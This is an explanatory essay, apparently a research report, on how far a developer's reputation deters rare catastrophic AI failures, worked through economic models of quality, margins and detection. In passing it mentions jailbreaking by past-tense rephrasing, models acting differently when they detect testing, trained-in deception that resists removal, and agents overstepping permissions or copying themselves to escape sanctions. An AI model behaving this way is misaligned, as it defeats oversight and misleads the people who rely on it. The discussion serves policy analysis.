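# How far a developer's reputation can deter rare catastrophic failures of deployed AI

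## What does it mean to rely on a developer's reputation for safety?

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out longer tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their developers are the companies that train these models on large amounts of data and sell access to the public and other businesses. For the most part, developers also decide how much effort to put into making a model safe. A few governments have begun to turn good practice into law, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, found that most risk management was still voluntary.

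To rely on a developer's reputation for safety is to expect the fear of losing customers and investors to keep it careful, as an inspector or a court otherwise would. Customers chose the developer partly out of trust, investors bought shares expecting those customers to stay, and a serious accident could drive both away. A diner who cannot see into a restaurant's kitchen similarly relies on the owner wanting customers to come back. This reasoning is often sound, but less obviously so when the accident is very unlikely, comes to light late, hurts people who have no dealings with the company, or costs more than the company is worth.

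### Why outsiders cannot check a system beforehand

Developers train an AI model instead of programming its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

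That leaves testing, but a test covers only a small sample of what users will do. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A model can also score well on tests and still be unreliable. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did.

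A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then acts differently, the result may reveal little about real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes methods for measuring how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The problem may be partly solvable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared conventional tests with tests that imitate real use, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Rates of evaluation awareness in the imitations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use, much closer than in conventional tests.

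Outsiders face these difficulties with less information than the developer. The developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. It keeps much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Independent scientists cannot rebuild a leading model to find out, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) compares the buyer's position to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (bad used cars), because buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad ones with the same marketing discount every seller's claims equally, and careful sellers get no reward for their care.

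A developer's reputation can help buyers who cannot inspect a model, because they can still consider what the developer would lose if it turned out badly. A company that hopes to serve the same hospitals and banks for decades has more to lose by skimping on safety than one that may vanish next month. Its promise is therefore more credible, even though buyers know no more about the model itself. Buyers may pay somewhat above cost for such a promise, and a developer that breaks it is punished by losing that margin.

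### The terms

Reputation, in the economist Jonathan Karpoff's sense, is the present value of the better terms a firm gets because others trust it to perform as promised. Suppose that trust lets a developer earn $1 billion a year more, indefinitely, than an unknown firm with the same model. At a discount rate of 10%, its reputation would be worth $10 billion. Fame and admiration count only to the extent that they improve those terms.

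Franchise value, written V, is the value of a firm's expected future profits, which the firm loses if it fails or a regulator closes it. If the same developer expects profits of $5 billion a year, V is $50 billion. The developer loses up to $10 billion in a scandal that destroys trust but doesn't close the company, and the full $50 billion if it is closed. The total market value of the firm's shares is a convenient proxy for V.

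A counterparty is someone who deals with the firm, such as a customer, supplier, employee, lender or investor. A bank that licenses the firm's model to answer its clients' questions is a counterparty. A third party is someone whom the firm harms but who has no dealings with it, such as a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake sexual image using the model. Unlike the bank, she cannot respond by taking her business elsewhere.

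A catastrophic failure is a failure, or a linked set of failures, of a deployed AI system whose harm, H, is on the order of a large company's value or greater. For example, an AI agent might disable payment systems across a continent and cause several hundred billion dollars of losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses a much lower threshold of $100 million, which the largest developers could pay without much difficulty.

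### From a failure to a better-behaved model

Suppose an agent that handles office email occasionally gives login details to a fraudster who knows how to ask. Concern for its reputation will lead the developer to improve the agent only if it expects that someone would notice such a failure and trace it to the developer, and that customers, investors, staff or regulators would then react in ways that cost it money. That expectation must also lead the developer to spend more on training, testing and monitoring, and the spending must make the agent behave better. The failure itself doesn't have to happen, since the developer may take care to prevent it.

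If failures are rare enough, careless and careful developers have much the same safety record. A system with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year has about a 99% chance of going ten years without one, so buyers can learn almost nothing from its developer's clean record. They can more easily judge an email agent that often leaks information.

A failure can damage a developer's reputation only if someone notices it. A leaked password can go unnoticed, and people seem to be poor judges even of systems they use themselves. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants decided whether to rely on AI systems, some of which were low quality. Participants who received no information about quality learned little about how common the bad systems were. Partial disclosure helped them avoid bad systems, but it helped less as those systems became more common. These were everyday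 tasks, and a catastrophe would be harder to overlook than a mediocre prediction, but the small leaks that come before a catastrophe could easily be missed.

The cause of even an obvious disaster may be hard to trace. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Several companies may also stand between the developer and the harm, with one adapting the model, another building a product on it and a third deploying the product. Each can blame the others, and outsiders rarely have the records to determine who is at fault.

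Reputation deters a developer only if the people who learn the facts about a failure are willing and able to penalize the developer. Customers can cancel, investors can sell, engineers can resign and regulators can open an investigation. But customers may not want to cancel if they are still content with the product and the victims are strangers. They also can't leave if they have nowhere to go, which is a real possibility when a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

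The developer's managers also have to recognize the danger in advance. Even a large penalty won't deter them if they don't believe they could face it. Trout thinks overconfidence is a particular hazard in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, partly because people tend to leave low-probability disasters out of their plans.

A firm that foresees a failure must still spend money to prevent it, and competition can discourage this. If it delays a release for further tests, it may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this supply chain, competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the model provider can invest too little because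 it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates for everyone else. Since only known failures damage a firm's reputation, a firm can also protect itself by hiding failures, which costs less than preventing them.

Weaknesses along the chain multiply, so the developer's expected loss can be small even when no single step seems very weak. Suppose people notice four in five failures, investigators trace half of those to the developer, and the reaction then wipes out half of V. The developer's expected loss from a failure is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or a fifth of V.

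### Motivating the developer and motivating the model

A developer that fears losing money can use some of it to pay for researchers' time, longer tests, slower releases and people who monitor the system in use. The money cannot directly make the model behave well, because the model has no financial stake in the company.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains this difference using the economics of agency, which studies how one person gets another to act on their behalf. An employer can motivate a human employee with a bonus or the threat of dismissal because the employee cares about money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to pursue, which by default doesn't include income of its own. Kolt adds that such incentives often address the wrong problem. A bonus can address a chief executive's disloyalty, but it wouldn't help a customer-service agent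 that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation because it lacks competence.

Reputation can only motivate a developer to put more effort into safety, and that effort helps only as far as developers know how to make models safe, which at present is not very far. Safeguards that developers add after the initial training can fail when a user writes in a language that was uncommon in the training data. In experiments, researchers have trained models to give false information in order to complete a task, and the behaviour survived attempts to remove it. Even a developer with everything to lose could therefore release a dangerous model in good faith. The one measure that requires no understanding of the model is to hold it back, which is also likely to be the most expensive measure for a company whose value rests on selling models.

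Some writers propose giving the AI agent itself something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) revives the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let a slave trade with and that capped the master's liability. An AI agent with a comparable fund would have property that a sanction could take away. But the paper concedes that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owner of a failed firm starts another under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between keeping its good reputation and exploiting it. When new identities are easy to obtain, a stronger reputation does not necessarily make the agent behave better, because it is also worth more to an agent that means to exploit it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will nevertheless have to give AI agents incentives of their own, and that it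 must first be able to tell one agent from another. Kolt worries that an agent with its own interests would have conflicts of interest with the person it serves, which agency law exists to control.

A large developer cannot escape its reputation as easily as an agent can, because its staff, contracts and data centres stay where they are. That is a good reason to put reputational pressure on the developer, but it does not tie the model's conduct any more closely to the developer's effort.

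### Liability, regulation and insurance

Careless firms also face liability, a court-enforced duty to compensate the people they harm. In American law, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people who have no contract with it. Liability thus covers third parties, at least on paper, and the money goes to the victim. When customers leave, the firm loses business but the victim gets nothing. But customers can leave the same day because of a rumour, whereas a lawsuit requires proof of causation and can take years or even decades.

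Regulators set rules in advance and can fine a firm for breaking one before anyone is harmed, while customers usually react only after they hear of trouble.

An insurer pays the firm's damages in return for a regular premium. This alone makes the firm less careful, because someone else bears the loss. But if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and charges less for better ones, the firm faces a yearly bill that shrinks when it takes more care, instead of a remote loss. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks this is most promising for catastrophes, provided the law requires developers to buy insurance.

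Regulation, liability and reputation overlap in practice. A regulator that closes a developer destroys its franchise value, and a trial can reveal facts that drive customers away. Liability and reputation are also both limited as deterrents, because a court cannot take more than the company has, and customers and investors cannot take away more than V.

### Two views of how far reputation reaches

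The more hopeful view is that buyers and investors punish bad conduct so severely that the state needs to add little. Karpoff's research on corporate fraud is one of its main supports. In a University of Washington article, he says that firms that commit fraud face market penalties far larger than any legal penalty they might face, and that what keeps people honest in business is "largely the discipline provided by the market". Trout cites a similar argument about dangerous products from the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who say that market forces can partly or even wholly replace liability where buyers factor the risk of injury into what they are willing to pay. Someone who holds this view of AI can add that users and researchers constantly try out new models, and that a business that depends on trust can collapse quickly.

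The pessimistic view is that the same forces fail in the cases that matter most. Bengio and colleagues observe that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Trout also finds market discipline insufficient for catastrophes that strike people who are not customers. Even a sensible firm would spend too little on safety if it weighed only its own losses, because most of the harm would fall on others.

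Much of the evidence for the hopeful view comes from favorable cases, in which firms harm people who deal with them. Fraud mostly cheats such people, and the argument about products concerns goods that injure their own buyers. This evidence doesn't show what happens when an AI agent wrecks the systems of people who never bought it. A defender of market discipline can answer that customers would still leave, because a developer that let this happen to strangers might let it happen to them. That is plausible, and the record of accidents in other industries can be used to test it.

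## How does the fear of losing customers keep quality high?

A good name deters a seller from cheating only if it is worth more than the money the seller could make by cheating. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when this condition holds. The idea that reputation keeps traders honest was much older, but Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, pointed out that even a seller with a famous brand might do better to break its promises for a temporary profit, and asked when this would be so.

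### Why a trusted seller must earn a margin

In Klein and Leffler's model, no court enforces promises about quality, buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it, and managers care only about wealth. The other assumptions favour reputation. Buyers learn how good a product is by using it and tell each other at no cost. If a seller cheats a single customer, everyone knows by the next period and nobody trusts the seller again. The seller also cannot return to the industry under a new name.

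Every seller in a fully competitive market cheats. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so an honest seller earns nothing on its future sales and loses nothing when those sales disappear. It can make a worse product, sell it at the full price for one period and keep what it saved. Buyers foresee this and will pay only the price of the worst product. The good product then vanishes from the market, although people would have paid what it costs to make.

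A price above cost can give a seller reason to keep its promise of quality, because the seller then profits from every future sale. It keeps the promise as long as the discounted value of those profits exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call the extra payment "protection money". They find the same idea in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers trust them with precious metals.

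Raising the price also makes cheating more profitable, since a cheating seller collects the extra margin too. But it collects the margin once, while an honest seller collects it every year, so a high enough price usually makes honesty more profitable. The exception is a seller that can expand its sales enormously before anyone discovers the cheating. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, it would have to add more than 20 times its honest output. Few factories could do that. A software company might find it easier, though one that sells access to AI models still needs computers to run them.

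Newcomers who want a share of the margin can't win customers by charging less, because buyers take a lower price as a sign that the seller has too little to lose. Instead they spend money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. Equipment serves the same purpose if the firm couldn't resell it. An AI developer's data centres are therefore weak collateral, since another company could rent them. Its spending on training a model is stronger collateral, provided that nobody will use the model once they distrust its maker.

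The seller must also expect to make future sales. If everyone knows when it will close, no margin is large enough to keep it honest in the last period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect it to cheat then, so it has no future sales to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period. Klein and Leffler's argument still holds if nobody knows the closing date for certain. Real people also seem to be less ruthless than the theory assumes. *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod 2006) reviews experiments in which players who know which round is the last cooperate at first and begin to cheat only near the end. A developer that is about to run out of money is in a similar position to those players in their final rounds.

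A firm that expects its sales to rise needs a smaller profit margin today to make keeping quality high worthwhile, because more of its profit will come later. This should strengthen the incentive for AI developers, many of whose investors are paying for growth.

### Shapiro's price for quality

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the economist Carl Shapiro worked out how large the margin must be. He considers a market with many small firms, each of which chooses a quality q in every period. Producing at that quality costs c(q), and the firm can charge p(q) if buyers expect that quality. The law doesn't allow firms to sell below a minimum quality, q₀. The interest rate for one period is r. A firm's reputation is the quality it delivered in the previous period.

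Suppose an AI customer-service agent costs its developer $100 a year per customer with proper safety work and $60 without it, and r is 10%.

An honest firm earns p(q) − c(q) this year and every year after. The most tempting way to cheat is to cut quality to the minimum, collect p(q) − c(q₀) once and leave the market. Honesty pays if

(1 + r)/r × [p(q) − c(q)] ≥ p(q) − c(q₀)

Multiplying both sides by r and collecting the terms in p(q) gives a floor for the price:

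p(q) ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

The ceiling comes from newcomers. Buyers don't yet trust a new firm, so in its first year it has to accept the price of the minimum quality while paying for the high quality. After that it earns the same margin as everyone else. If this were profitable, more firms would enter, so in equilibrium

p(q₀) − c(q) + (1/r)[p(q) − c(q)] ≤ 0

or, rearranged,

p(q) ≤ c(q) + r[c(q) − p(q₀)]

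Buyers of the minimum quality have nothing to fear, since no seller can offer anything worse, and competition brings its price down to its cost. That means p(q₀) = c(q₀), and the floor and the ceiling coincide:

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

The customer-service agent must therefore sell for $104. An honest developer earns $4 a year per customer forever, which is worth $44 including this year's payment. A developer that cheats collects $104 and spends $60, so it also makes $44. A new developer loses $40 in its first year, and the $4 a year it earns afterward is worth $40, so it gains nothing by entering. The $4 margin repays what the firm spent on earning trust, though it looks like excess profit.

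Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, derive the same price from a simpler model and point out two weaknesses. First, firms may never begin to build reputations. If buyers expect every new firm to sell low quality, no firm gains by selling high quality, so firms do sell low quality. Second, buyers have to know what quality costs. Suppose that proper safety work brings the cost of the agent to $120 instead of $100. The price that keeps the developer honest is then $126, and a customer who is reassured by paying $104 is mistaken. Outsiders rarely know what an AI developer would have to spend to make a model safe.

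Nobody cheats in Shapiro's market, which is hard to reconcile with experience. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price*, add random changes in each firm's costs. A restaurant with a good name may then find its standards too expensive to keep up this year and serve worse food at the old price. Diners know roughly how many restaurants are doing this, but not which ones. Shapiro found that a higher legal minimum for quality always makes trusted products cheaper, because a cheat saves less. If the law forced every developer to spend at least $80 on the agent, for example, the margin would fall from $4 to $2. But Panzar and Savage find that once some trusted firms cheat, a higher minimum can raise or lower the price.

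### When buyers see quality late or seldom

Sellers of ordinary goods can often earn a margin as small as $4 on a $100 product, which is a good reason to think reputation works well for them. But the figure is based on buyers discovering a product's quality within a year of paying for it.

Because r is the interest rate for one period, it depends on how often customers decide whether to buy again. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a customer who can cancel every month has to pay a margin of about 33 cents a year for the developer to keep quality high, while a customer with a three-year contract has to pay about $14 a year.

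Shapiro then supposes that customers discover quality only after n periods, during which the firm goes on collecting the high price. In the formula, r becomes (1 + r)ⁿ − 1, which is close to rn when r and n are small. If it takes two years to notice that the agent is unsafe, the margin needed is $8.40, or $8 by the approximation. Over longer delays, the approximation understates the margin needed by more. With a ten-year delay, the margin must be 159% of the cost saved, but rn gives only 100%. Shapiro (1982) makes the more general point in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation can only work imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag.

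Buyers may never discover some qualities of a product. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of an attribute that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. A driver can own a car for ten years without learning whether its airbag works. If s is the chance that buyers see the true quality in any one period, Shapiro shows that r becomes r/s.

The reasoning is short. Write m for the firm's yearly margin and g for what it saves each year by cutting quality. If it cheats this year, it gains g. With probability s someone notices, and the firm loses all its future margins, which are worth m/r. Cheating doesn't pay as long as g is no more than s × m/r, and so

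m ≥ (r/s) × g

With r at 10% and s at 1 in 1,000, r/s is 100, so the margin has to be 100 times the cost saved. The developer of the customer-service agent saves $40 by skipping the safety work, so the customer would have to pay a margin of $4,000 a year on a service that costs $100 to provide. Klein and Leffler allow for this case. The price that guarantees quality may exceed what the quality is worth to buyers, and then nobody makes the good product.

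The margin needed depends heavily on whether s is so low. If the careless developer's agent also made small mistakes of the same kind, and these came to light every other year, s would be one half and a margin of $8 would be enough. s is 1 in 1,000 when only a disaster reveals the carelessness, and buyers can infer little from the years without one.

### From margins to accidents

The same condition can apply to accidents instead of prices. A margin of m a year forever is worth m/r, which in this simple model is the firm's value, V. The condition for honesty then becomes g ≤ s × V, meaning the firm takes care as long as the care costs no more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the firm's value.

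MacLeod reaches much the same conclusion for goods that usually work but occasionally fail, treating quality as the probability that they work. If a failure drives the buyer away, the seller will spend on quality until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the buyer's future trade. But MacLeod notes that careful sellers' goods sometimes fail too, so buyers who leave after every failure end many good relationships. He therefore prefers warranties for such goods, which work if the seller can afford to pay.

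An AI developer considering a safeguard against a catastrophic failure faces the same sum, but three of the things that Klein and Leffler take for granted may not hold. People may never trace the accident to the developer, they may do so only years later, and the developer may keep much of its business afterwards. Each possibility adds a term. Going by the money that its reputation puts at stake, the developer will pay for a safeguard if its yearly cost is less than

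Δp × d × k × f × V

Everyone together would want the safeguard if its yearly cost is less than

Δp × H

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | Fall in the yearly probability of the accident that the safeguard brings about | 0.0009 |
| d | Chance that people trace the accident to the firm | 1 |
| k | Discount for the delay before the firm pays for it | 1 |
| f | Fraction of its value that the firm loses | 30% |
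| V | Value of the firm | $500 billion |
| H | Harm that the accident does to everyone | $5 trillion |

In the example, a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a fall of 0.0009. The values of d and k are as favourable to reputation as possible. Everyone learns at once who is responsible, and the firm immediately loses 30% of its value, or $150 billion. The safeguard is worth 0.0009 × $150 billion, or $135 million a year, to the firm and 0.0009 × $5 trillion, or $4.5 billion a year, to society. Reputation therefore supplies 3% of the incentive the firm ought to have. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, a firm that considers only its own losses will reject it, even though it prevents more than four times that much expected harm.

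The 3% is d × k × f × V divided by H. It does not depend on Δp, which appears on both sides and cancels. A cheaper or more effective safeguard is more likely to pass the firm's test, but the firm still counts 3 cents of every dollar of harm.

The firm's incentive depends heavily on H, the harm the accident causes. If the accident did $150 billion of harm instead of $5 trillion, the firm's loss would equal the harm, and its incentive would be exactly right. If a smaller accident still cost the firm 30% of its value, it would spend more on prevention than the harm justified. The same company can therefore be over-cautious about a scandal and far too relaxed about a catastrophe, which is one way to reconcile the hopeful and pessimistic views of market discipline. Even if the $5 trillion accident wiped out the entire company, reputation would supply only 10% of the incentive needed.

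The 30% figure is an assumption, and falls in share prices after real accidents would be a better guide. The calculation leaves out fines and damages to isolate the effect of reputation. Like Klein and Leffler's model, it also leaves out conscience. A developer whose managers would be horrified to cause a catastrophe may spend much more than $135 million, but fear of losing customers wouldn't be the reason for the extra spending.

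### What buyers have to do

Reputation works only if buyers learn about quality, pass on what they learn and can switch sellers. Klein and Leffler assume all of this, and also that buyers know who they are buying from.

The market for unofficial access to AI models shows what can happen when that simpler condition fails. OpenAI and Google don't sell access to their models everywhere, and some researchers use cheaper unofficial resellers instead. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services, which 187 academic papers had used. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them. The team then tested 24 models sold by three of the most popular services, comparing the answers with each model's characteristic patterns. About 46% failed to match the model the service claimed to sell. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% when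 accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

Klein and Leffler would predict roughly this of sellers who can disappear, but their buyers would have taken the low price as a warning, and many researchers evidently didn't. The pattern test is probabilistic and can't show that a reseller meant to deceive anyone. The team also treated the official services as the standard of comparison, so the results don't show that a famous name keeps a provider honest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that any company selling access to a model, however well known, could quietly substitute a cheaper one, and that customers who can only send questions and read answers would struggle to tell. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that small providers have less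 reputation to lose, but also that carmakers with a great deal to lose falsified data on emissions, which buyers couldn't check either.

*Trust or Check? (2026)* models repeated dealings between users and a developer. In the model, users monitor the developer less once they trust it. Developers tend to offer safe systems when monitoring takes fairly little effort and unsafe behaviour brings a meaningful punishment. Monitoring is easy for a programmer who sees every day whether an AI system's code runs, but no customer can check in the same way for a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

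Reputation also depends on customers telling others what they learn about a product. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating is more profitable when customers forget and when new customers haven't heard about past problems. A large firm gains less from this, because a dissatisfied customer's friends probably use the same product and will be interested in the complaint. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that word of mouth can bring good firms more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after using the product. Popular AI models should benefit from word of mouth when users can notice the fault. But if a model might one day help to shut down a power grid, its users may be satisfied with it until then and recommend it to others.

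Even when users notice a fault, they may blame someone other than the developer. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy assumes that the developer of the underlying AI model suffers no direct loss of reputation (d = 0). The developer still has some reason to make its model safer, because travel agencies will pay more for one that does less damage to their reputations. But that incentive reflects only the losses the agencies themselves expect. Tsoy's analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

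According to the *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs and low running costs tend to spend too little on safety. It adds that releasing risky models could damage a developer's reputation over the longer term, which might give it more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition alone would. If Klein and Leffler are right, the strength of this incentive depends on margins. When a price war pushes the price of using a model down to the cost of running it, developers have little future profit to lose. The money already spent on training doesn't count toward the margin, since a developer can't get it back by cheating on quality. A company can therefore report large losses and still have a margin worth protecting.

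Large margins aren't enough either. Shapiro's trusted firms have no market power, and buyers pay extra only because they trust the firms. An AI developer may also earn a margin because its customers have built their own software around its models or can find nothing as good elsewhere. This margin raises V, but customers would keep paying it even if they stopped trusting the developer. If $400 billion of a company's $500 billion value came from this dependence, distrust could remove at most $100 billion, and f could not exceed 20%.

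## What changes when the failure is very rare?

When a failure is very rare, buyers learn almost nothing from a developer's clean record, and the developer itself may not know how safe its model is.

### What buyers learn from ten quiet years

Suppose again that a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over ten years, a careful developer that uses it has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, compared with 99.0% for a careless developer that doesn't.

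Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, a buyer who sees ten years without a catastrophe should multiply the odds that the developer is careful by 99.9/99.0, or about 1.009. A buyer who started out 50% sure would be 50.2% sure after those ten years, and would need about 2,400 years without a catastrophe to be 90% sure.

| Buyer's initial belief that the developer is careful | After ten years without a catastrophe | After one catastrophe |
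|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 47% |
| 99% | 99.01% | 91% |

As in the market for lemons, buyers can't tell the careful developer from the careless one, so they pay both the same price, and only the careful one pays for the safeguard. In this case, Shapiro's r/s rule requires a margin 100 times the cost saved by skipping the safeguard.

Real buyers have even less evidence. Developers replace their leading models so often that most of a ten-year record would cover models nobody uses any more, although it would still be some evidence about the company's habits. Pooling several companies' records gives buyers more years of evidence, but ten careless developers would together still have a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and buyers couldn't use the pooled record to choose among them.

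Buyers learn much more from a catastrophe, which is ten times as likely to happen to the careless developer. But careful developers are sometimes unlucky, so a buyer who was 99% sure that a developer was careful should still be 91% sure afterwards. If customers left only because of what they had learned about the developer's care, a very trusted developer would lose little. They may leave anyway because they are angry or frightened, or because a regulator has closed the service.

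### Rare per use and rare per year

A fault that occurs once in a billion uses appears about once a day in a service with a billion daily uses, and the chance of a week passing without it is below 1 in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, whereas typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands.

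When a fault occurs daily, users and journalists will soon collect examples of it, and the developer's reputation will suffer, provided that the people who see the fault object to it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison and gets a correct answer has no reason to complain, so failures like this can happen every day without hurting the developer's reputation until somebody uses the answer.

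A determined attacker can also make a rare failure almost certain by repeating a request. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 100,000 tries, a program that sends it 500,000 times has a 99% chance of getting an answer. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chance of at least one harmful answer could likewise be high even though no single query was likely to produce one.

These calculations treat each use as an independent draw, but every copy of a model is identical, and some faults need a trigger that affects all the copies at once. Suppose a model manages payments for thousands of companies, and every copy would respond disastrously to the failure of a particular clearing bank. If the bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, the yearly risk of disaster is also 1 in 1,000, whether the model has a million users or a billion. The billions of payments it handles correctly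 beforehand are no evidence about what it will do when the bank fails. Thousands of human clerks would make different mistakes, and the early mistakes might alert the other clerks.

Some catastrophes could require both a rare fault and rare circumstances. An agent might overstep its permissions once in a million tasks, mostly with trivial results, until it does so in a system where the result is a disaster. People would then see the fault many times before it did serious damage. How far reputation can deter catastrophes depends a good deal on how many of them follow visible minor failures like these.

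### When fear of an accident keeps a firm careful

Game theorists call a sudden event "bad news" if carelessness makes it more likely. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who deal with each other repeatedly but have only imperfect information about each other's conduct. Each partner has reason to cooperate if a bad result would lead the other to stop cooperating.

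In their model, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, because the partners care more about the future. But when the interest rate is already low, reporting results sooner makes cooperation harder, and so does letting the partners change their behaviour more often. Honest effort sometimes produces bad results, and punishing those results damages a good partnership. If the partners review their results only once a quarter, the threat of a single punishment can discourage slacking throughout the quarter, and they can forgive one bad day. As MacLeod noted, customers have a similar problem when they leave careful sellers after bad luck.

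*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) describes another result from this line of research. When partners can change their behaviour very often, only sudden bad news can keep them cooperating, because good news and gradual impressions are too noisy. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on reputation to prevent accidents, since an accident is sudden bad news, but the size of the punishment is a problem.

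Suppose that carelessness saves a firm g a year and raises its yearly probability of an accident from a to b. If customers take away business worth P after each accident, carelessness doesn't pay as long as

(b − a) × P ≥ g

The smallest punishment P that deters carelessness is g/(b − a). A careful firm still has an accident with probability a each year, so it loses an average of a × P = g × a/(b − a) per year through bad luck.

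In the example above, a is 0.0001 and b is 0.001. If carelessness saves $1 billion a year, the punishment P must be $1.1 trillion, more than twice the value of a $500 billion company, although the careful firm's average loss through bad luck is only $111 million a year. If accidents were a thousand times more frequent, with a at 0.1 and b at 1, that average loss would be the same, but a punishment of $1.1 billion would be enough. Rarity therefore leaves the careful firm's average loss unchanged but increases the punishment needed, eventually beyond what any firm has to lose.

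In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) work out the best contract for a manager whose unseen effort makes large losses less likely. The manager is paid only after a long enough period without a loss. Any loss stops the payments, and repeated losses shrink the business.

The condition that keeps the manager careful is another form of the inequality above. Biais and colleagues show that after every loss, the manager must forfeit at least the private benefit of slacking divided by the rise in the rate of losses that slacking causes. The benefit grows with the size of the business, so a larger business needs a larger stake. But a manager who has little left can't forfeit much. Suppose the contract requires a stake of $10 million per plant, and the manager of ten plants has $150 million at stake. If an accident costs the manager $100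 million, the remaining $50 million is enough to guarantee careful management of only five plants, so the other five must close under the contract.

This result depends on someone being able to commit to such a contract and enforce it. Biais and colleagues suggest this party might be a financier, an insurer or society at large. Scattered customers can't order a developer to halve its operations, although they may have a similar effect by leaving. The model also assumes that everyone sees a loss when it happens and that the manager knows how to make one less likely.

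Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn study how a firm decides whether to invest in quality. The product is either good or bad, and the firm's reputation is the probability buyers assign to the product being good. Quality lasts until a change in technology makes it obsolete, and the firm's investment at that time determines the new quality. In one version of the model, good products never break down and bad ones do so at an average rate of μ per year, so a single breakdown reveals that the product is bad and destroys the firm's reputation.

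Firms with good reputations then have the most reason to invest, because they have the most to lose. If quality becomes obsolete at least as fast as bad products break down, a firm that has lost its reputation gives up, and buyers who expect this never trust it again. Even a firm with a perfect reputation will invest only if

[λ/(r + λ + μ)] × μ(1 − c)/r > c

Here c is the cost of investing, as a share of what a good product is worth to buyers, r is the interest rate, and λ is the rate at which quality becomes obsolete. Suppose r is 10% and quality is renewed about once a year, as it might be for a developer that releases a new model annually. If bad products break down every two years on average, the firm will invest as long as c is below about 76%. If they break down every 1,000 years, c must be below 0.9%. Investing would be worthwhile for society as a whole at any cost up to 91%. As μ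 approaches zero, so does the left side of the inequality, and no firm invests.

Assuming that good products never break down makes reputation look more effective. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when good products sometimes do break down, firms with nearly perfect reputations stop investing in quality, because buyers who are almost certain of a firm's quality hardly change their minds after a breakdown. For example, a buyer's confidence in a firm's quality might fall only from 99% to 91% after a catastrophe.

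### What a developer can learn from testing

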